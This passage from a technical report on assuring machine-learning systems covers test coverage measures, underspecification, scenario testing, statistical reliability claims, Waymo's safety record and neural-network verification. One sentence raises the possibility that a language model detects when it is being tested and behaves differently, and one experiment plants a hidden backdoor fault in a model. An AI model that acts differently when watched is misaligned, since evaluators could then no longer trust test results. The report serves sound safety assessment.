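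They then compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial inputs, in 29 cases covering nine combinations of model and dataset and several attacks. Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in only one case, and a negative correlation in 13. The best of the five structural measures, which counts units pushed above their training range, had a moderate correlation in five cases. Results were similar for the share of inputs that the model got wrong. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) had earlier generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage. These tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural.

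Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, did better. It compares the unit outputs for each test input with those for the training data, and measures how much of the range from familiar to unusual the tests reach. One version had at least a moderate correlation with adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations. However, it depends on settings for which Chen and colleagues found no guidance. When they lowered the upper end of the range to exclude the most unusual tenth of the inputs, the correlation for a digit classifier under one attack fell from 0.91 to −0.21.

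Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure from 2023 based on how widely the units' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though the testers have run more tests. The measure's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if testers start with +5 and −5, but 100 if they start with +10 and −10. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

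Coverage measures have some value. Usman and colleagues replaced up to 10% of a test set with adversarial images while keeping its size fixed, and ten of 14 measures rose. Five rose when they added images with a small white square that triggered a hidden fault they had planted in the model. Multisection and boundary coverage rose in both experiments. The adversarial result may be partly due to the crude attack, which made large changes to the images. Chen and colleagues found that such images push units out of their usual range more easily than subtler ones do. Low coverage can also be a warning. A simulated test set for a small network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway reached only 62% on a coarse multisection measure, compared with 85% or more for the standard digit and object test sets, which suggests that the simulated images were too alike.

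Even in ordinary software, full coverage does not prove a program correct, but a reviewer can look at an uncovered line, work out what it is for and write the missing test. An uncovered unit in a neural network has no stated purpose, so the reviewer learns that the tests are missing something but not what it is.

### Models with the same score and different behaviour

Developers also can't tell from good test results which of many possible models they have built. The random starting weights and the order of the training examples depend on a number called the random seed. Different seeds lead to different trained weights, and many sets of weights do equally well on the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same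 on ordinary test data.

To see how much such models differ, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one particular kind of behaviour. The table gives the 50 models' average accuracy and the standard deviation, which measures how far individual models typically are from the average.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
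|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |

The models' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted ones. Two models with the same score also made different mistakes. On average, a pair gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. A larger model first trained on about 300 million images showed the same pattern.

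The drop from 76% to 20% matters more in absolute terms than the spread around 20%, since no developer would want to use any of these models on heavily pixelated images. The medical results are closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of new images did not easily explain the difference. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in how well they handled some skin types, though the researchers describe that evidence as exploratory.

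This is a problem for certification that relies on the development process, because two teams could use the same data, code and checks and still end up with models that behave differently in the field. The evidence therefore has to concern one specific set of weights, and a developer who retrains with a new seed cannot simply reuse the old results. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend that developers define stress tests for every model meant for real use, but these tests help only with requirements that somebody has thought of.

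### What tests can still establish

A failed test proves that the model breaks a requirement, but a passed stress test shows only that the model met one requirement on the inputs tried. Testing on a large random sample gives an estimate of the model's average accuracy on further inputs from the same source. All of these conclusions assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in service, which may not be true of a language model that detects when it is being tested. Within these limits, testers can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing them well.

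In scenario-based testing, engineers describe the conditions of use and choose tests from each kind of situation. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends analysing equivalence classes in this way. For a car's camera, the conditions might include weather, landscape and whether something partly hides a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 conditions with three possible values each, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. They propose covering every pair of values instead. The 190 pairs of conditions have nine combinations of values each, which makes 1,710, and each test scene covers 190 of them. However, people define these classes, and the network's behaviour can vary within a class. It may detect one pedestrian in the rain at dusk and miss the next, so one success per class proves much less than it would for ordinary code.

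Search-based testing uses an algorithm to look for inputs that make the model fail. The algorithm needs a way to recognise failure without a person labelling every new image. *DeepXplore* runs several networks built for the same task and looks for images on which they disagree. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe DeepTest, which adds fog, rain, blur or rotation to road scenes and checks whether the steering command changes when it should not. A successor, DeepRoad, generates more realistic snow and rain, and found thousands of inconsistencies in well-known driving networks. In a comparison by the developers of another tool, even large numbers of random tests were ineffective at finding adversarial examples, while a systematic search did well.

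Neither method beats random sampling in every case. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares scenario tests with random tests, which sample situations at the rate they occur on the road. Suppose a car has a single fault that appears in only one of 100 kinds of situation, and testers can run only 1,000 tests.

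- If that situation makes up 0.1% of driving and the car fails in one in ten such cases, random testing has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. Running ten tests of each kind raises the chance to 65%.
- If it makes up 20% of driving and the car fails in one in 200 such cases, random testing has a 63% chance, and ten tests of each kind have only 5%.

Scenario testing is better than random testing at finding rare dangers, but random testing is better at finding the faults that cause most failures in use. The number of faults found can therefore be a poor measure of how much testing improves reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them hardly improved reliability.

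Most scenario tests run in simulators, and their results are valid only if the simulator resembles the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing failure rates in the two settings, but they note that if failures are rare, a small sample of road driving will usually contain none. A simulator that also produces no failures would then pass the check, even if it is unrealistic.

Scenario results can still contribute to an estimate of the overall failure rate if testers know how common each kind of situation is:

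θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

Here θ is the probability of failure in a randomly chosen situation, pᵢ is the share of situations in service that belong to kind i, and θᵢ is the probability of failure within that kind. In the first example above, the faulty kind contributes 0.001 × 0.1, or one failure in 10,000 situations. Coverage scores include neither pᵢ nor θᵢ, so the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. The shares are hard to estimate because roads and traffic change, and showing that each θᵢ is very small can take an enormous number of trials.

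## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

The longer a system runs without failing, the lower the failure rate its developer can claim. Aviation demands failure rates so low that demonstrating them this way would take longer than anyone can wait.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials do not affect one another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

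(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the condition becomes

n ≥ 3/p

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 1,000. The 95% confidence means that a system worse than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

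Three thousand trials are practical for many products. The limit for flight controls is one loss of function in 10⁹ hours, and showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. It started from the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the US, 1.09 per 100 million miles (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Showing that a car is at least as safe takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

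If deaths do occur, the test gets much longer. RAND estimated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles of testing. Over that distance, the car would cause about 43 deaths on average and human drivers about 54. Over much shorter distances, chance could easily hide or produce such a gap.

### Why Butler and Finelli gave up on measurement

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the case against testing as proof of extreme reliability. They were writing about hand-written code, which fails as if by chance because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with constant probability p, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is

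P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

Butler and Finelli set the requirement at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that barely met the requirement.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
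|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Fault-tolerant flight computers were also so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

Developers normally fix each bug that causes a failure, then continue testing. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict the repaired program's reliability, which might seem to shorten the test. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages. On the curve they fitted, each repair cut this probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

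A flight computer that reads ten inputs per second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, the program reaches this level after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a bug only after it appears, and the 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, the expected wait for that bug alone is 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the expected wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are valid only if a curve fitted to a few early bugs still holds for bugs many billions of times rarer.

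Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If testing one input takes R hours, the expected test time is

R · K · t / P

Testing therefore takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs in service but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second to 1,900 years at one per minute, 32 years at one per hour and 16 days at one per month. They did not expect this to help much in practice. Flight controls need at least ten inputs per second, systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computation on each one, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

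Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written versions side by side, because nobody could show that the versions would not fail together. Engineers could then either accept weaker requirements or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing. DO-178C, which relies on careful development, amounts to the second option.

### Whether fast simulation changes the answer

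Neural networks look like better candidates for this exception than the flight computers of 1993. A developer can copy a network at almost no cost and run it much faster than a camera takes pictures. Suppose a runway detector reads ten images per second and every wrong answer counts as a failure. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows one error in 3.6 × 10¹³ images, and under the rule of three the test needs about 10¹⁴ images without an error. A data centre that processed a million images per second would finish in about three and a half years, so computing power no longer rules out the test.

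Finding 10¹⁴ suitable images and the correct answer for each is harder. Collecting the images from real flights would require recording three billion hours of flying, which takes as long as testing the detector in the air. Labelling them by hand would take millions of years of work, even at one second per image.

A simulator solves both problems, because it generates each scene and so already has the correct answer. But the test measures only how often the detector fails in simulation. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs once in a million flight hours, and the detector always fails in it. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit, yet the detector could still pass every simulated test. To rely on the test, developers would have to show that the simulator's omissions cause less than one failure in a billion hours, which is about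 as hard as proving the original claim.

The exception is more useful for modest claims about models that handle separate cases. A developer with 30,000 correctly labelled and representative scans can run a diagnostic model on all of them in an afternoon. If the model makes no mistakes, the rule of three supports a claim that its error rate is below one in 10,000.

### Counting what was known before the test

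Bayesian inference lets an assessor take into account what developers knew about a system before they tested it, which the rule of three does not. The assessor expresses existing beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the test results. But a prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and the available evidence usually supports only a rough statement. The assessor has to make up the rest of the prior, and when a test produces few failures or none, the result can depend mainly on these made-up details.

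Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, for instance 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' goal g. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence. If the assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most p, has prior confidence c in the goal, and sees no failures in n miles, the result is

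final confidence = c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, g is a hundred times lower, and c is 90%. The odds that the car meets its goal are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal exactly has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a car with the human death rate has a 47% chance. The ratio of these chances is the required 2.1, so they need 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

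The reduction in test miles comes almost entirely from the prior. In the first case, the test only raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and the assessor must already be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods and look up how similar ones have performed. Assessors have no comparable basis for being so confident in a driving network alone. The method also never supports a claim stricter than g, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor offered no evidence for one.

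In the example with 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, according to the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for tests with failures. Under the most pessimistic prior, a good car now has a death rate close to the lowest they consider possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that this is not a good car.

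### Carrying the evidence over to a new version

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same. Developers who update it want to count the miles it has already driven, so Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover an old version, A, and a new version, B. The assessor must also specify how confident they are that B is no worse than A. The table continues the example above, in which A has driven 69 million miles without a death.

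| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record seems to count in B's favour. This is because the strong prior belief applied to A, while the assessor believes only that B is probably no worse than A. In this case, more clean miles for A eventually weaken the case for B, because they make it more likely that A was exceptionally good and that B has lost some of that quality.

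Traceability and a change impact analysis might justify 99% confidence for a small correction to ordinary code. It is harder to see what would justify it for a retrained network, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seed behaved very differently.

A history of improvement doesn't establish that a car is safe either. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, when a human driver takes over. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, but the 2020 paper warns against using them to decide whether a car is safe, because an update can make a car worse even while the overall trend is improving. The model would not reflect a harmful update until the next failure. Disengagements are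 also a poor measure of danger, since safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a hazard. The 2019 paper adds that if a death leads to a redesign, the earlier data on deaths may become obsolete.

### Assumptions that fail for learned systems

Even for a frozen model, the rule of three depends on a constant failure rate and independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures tend to be similar, so a system that receives one is likely to receive more. An error can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next error more likely.

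If a runway detector handles 30,000 independent images without an error, the test supports a claim that its error rate is below one in 10,000. But if the images come from 100 landings, and bad light would cause errors throughout a landing, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 30,000. It then supports only a claim that the detector makes errors in fewer than 3% of landings.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming outcomes are independent is sometimes harmless. In other cases it makes an assessment too optimistic, and testing may even be futile. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run without failures will eventually lower confidence in the system, because such a run may be a sign that outcomes are linked rather than that failures are rare.

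The calculation also assumes that each situation occurs as often in the test as it will in use. Testing a car in a dry city in summer does not show how it drives in snow. Even a correct estimate becomes outdated when conditions change after the test.

The calculation does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because p is an average over inputs that occur by chance. Random testing therefore gives no upper limit on how often a model will fail under attack, however long the test lasts.

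### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest body of evidence in this report. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes crash rates for these miles alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas, per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
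| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury figures mean that Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. Chance cannot explain the gap. The comparison counts all crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. One weakness is that many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

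Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the vehicles it examined.

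None of this shows how often the cars cause deaths. Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that figure applies only to a single unchanged system with no deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over this distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison.

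The figures do not cover freeways either. Waymo leaves freeway driving out of the human comparison and says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyse. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo had prepared by driving millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and had varied the simulated scenes to create more kinds of situation.

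In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times. SelfDrivingCars360 reports that five of these incidents happened in Phoenix on April 19. Waymo stopped freeway rides. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, reports that the company also recalled about 4,000 cars. Waymo made corrections and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

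On November 5, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes this and another incident, in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

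These incidents are consistent with the 82% figure, since they happened on roads outside the comparison. They also injured nobody, so they would not have counted as injury crashes anyway. They do show that a car can have an excellent overall record and still handle construction closures badly, because closures make up a small share of driving. The incidents also fit the pattern of clustered failures, as cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same place or on the same day. They recurred after the corrections, which shows that a developer's confidence in an update can be misplaced.

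Waymo changed its software throughout the 271 million miles. It combines all releases in its analysis because splitting the data into smaller groups would give less certain results. It notes that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current system. Waymo says it evaluates every new release separately before using it on the road.

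A single release could soon build up its own record for common events. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 38 injury crashes, compared with about seven at Waymo's average rate, which is a clear difference. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths over the same distance, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of a release's death rate.

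## What mathematical proofs about neural networks can cover

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A frozen model's weights are known numbers, so any precise statement about its outputs over a region of inputs is either true or false, and a computer can sometimes determine which. Researchers call this formal verification. It works well for small networks that take a few physical quantities as input. For networks that process images or text, it has so far been limited to small models, small changes to the input, or both.

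### The verification problem

A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

The verifier usually looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the set X whose output violates the condition ψ. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. The verifier may also run out of time or memory and leave the query undecided.

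For an image classifier, X usually contains every image within ε of one test image, and ψ requires the label to stay the same. A proof of this is a robustness certificate for that image. X can also be much larger. For a collision-avoidance network, it might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is more than ten miles away, whatever its direction.

### Why the on-off choices make it hard

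The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which switch off and output zero when their sum is negative. For any one on-off pattern, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But any pattern could contain a counterexample, and 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

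The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three terms are 0, the unit outputs 1 and y is 0. Otherwise, the unit outputs 0 and y is 1. The network then adds up the y values for all the clauses, and a few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. With 50 clauses, the sum can reach 50 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

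This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after it has corrected the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

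### Proofs about collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 small ACAS Xu networks that replace the two-gigabyte lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors on inputs between the ones tested.

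One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay on the favourable side of a threshold whenever an intruder was at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the drone carrying the system. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead.

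Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Thirty-five networks violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The requirement was wrong in this case, and a verifier cannot detect such an error by itself.

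### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Most current verifiers do not search through the on-off patterns directly. They first calculate limits that the output cannot exceed, which may be enough to prove the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the two main ways of doing this with a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

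y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Interval bounds record only the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so their sum z must lie in [−4, 4]. This range is correct but too wide, because y₁ and y₂ cannot both equal 2. That would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Linear bounds avoid this problem by expressing each quantity in terms of the original inputs. Here z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which gives the true range of [−2, 2].

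The excess width of interval bounds can grow rapidly from layer to layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds in several digit classifiers with interval bounds. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Linear bounds are no longer exact once the network contains ReLU units, because a straight line cannot follow a function with a bend. If the sum y entering a unit can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier uses the line

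ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

as an upper limit, and a line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 as a lower limit. The example shows the cost if the network computes w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) instead of z. Interval bounds allow w to reach 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, the linear limits are (y₁ + 2)/2 and (y₂ + 2)/2, which add up to x₁ + 2, so w can be at most 3. Its true maximum is 2.

If the property to prove is that w never exceeds 2.5, neither bound is tight enough. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem according to whether each unit is on or off:

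| First unit | Second unit | w equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

None of the four cases exceeds 2, so the property holds. Branch-and-bound always reaches an answer for a ReLU network given enough time, but each additional unit it splits can double the number of cases. Good linear bounds settle many cases before the verifier has to split them again.

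Graphics processors can bound hundreds of thousands of cases at once, but memory then becomes a limit. The weights between 4,096 inputs and a layer of 262,144 units take up about four gigabytes, and calculating the bounds takes much more. Vorobyov and Ilyushin roughly halved the peak memory per processor by splitting the calculation between two processors.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a new one from it. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The new classifier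 then gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The formula works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change δ. With two classes, the probability of the original label then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the bound the formula gives when pB = 1 − pA.

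For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, each value moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step (1/255). The certificate therefore does not cover an attack that shifts every value by one step, although it does cover larger changes to a few pixels. For example, a radius of 1.0 covers an attack that changes one colour value in each of ten pixels by 80 steps.

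Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that pA is at least 0.99. More copies make a false certificate less likely but take more computation. A runway detector that reads ten images per second and uses 300 copies of each has to run its network 3,000 times per second.

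In return, the method works for networks of any size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it on full-size ImageNet photographs, where no other certification method was feasible. They certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy on normal images fell from 67% to 57% to 44% across these radii, because larger radii require more noise, which hides more of the picture.

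### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The best recent evidence on verifiers that use bounds comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 queries (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

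The figure of 94% makes verification look more capable than it is. "Settled" includes refuted properties, which make up 1,182 of the winner's answers. Another 418 are proofs from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar trained numbers). A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551 queries, so nearly half were within reach of basic methods. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks are more useful:

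| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
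| Image classifier, ImageNet (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks are no longer hard to verify. Three tools solved all 186 queries, each within 116 seconds, including types of query that Reluplex failed to solve in 2017.

The two vision transformers have only about five times as many parameters but are much harder to verify. They are small versions, with two or three layers, of the kind of network behind current language models. They label about 60% and 62% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary models. Each query allows pixel values to change by at most 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries and left the other 77 undecided after 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes pictures that a simple method could certify and pictures that were successfully attacked, so the 123 proofs do not show what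 share of all pictures is safe.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor check on false proofs, because it contains few if any pictures with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

VGG16 has no undecided queries, despite its 138 million parameters. A network's size determines how much memory and computation each step takes, but the number of cases depends mainly on how many units the allowed change can switch on or off. If the change affects few pixels, or affects all of them very slightly, most units keep their state and the network is almost linear over the region. Each of the 18 queries concerns one photograph, with changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The results don't cover other photographs or larger changes.

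The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 of its queries, partly because a verifier can divide a two-dimensional input region into small pieces and check each one.

### Certified accuracy

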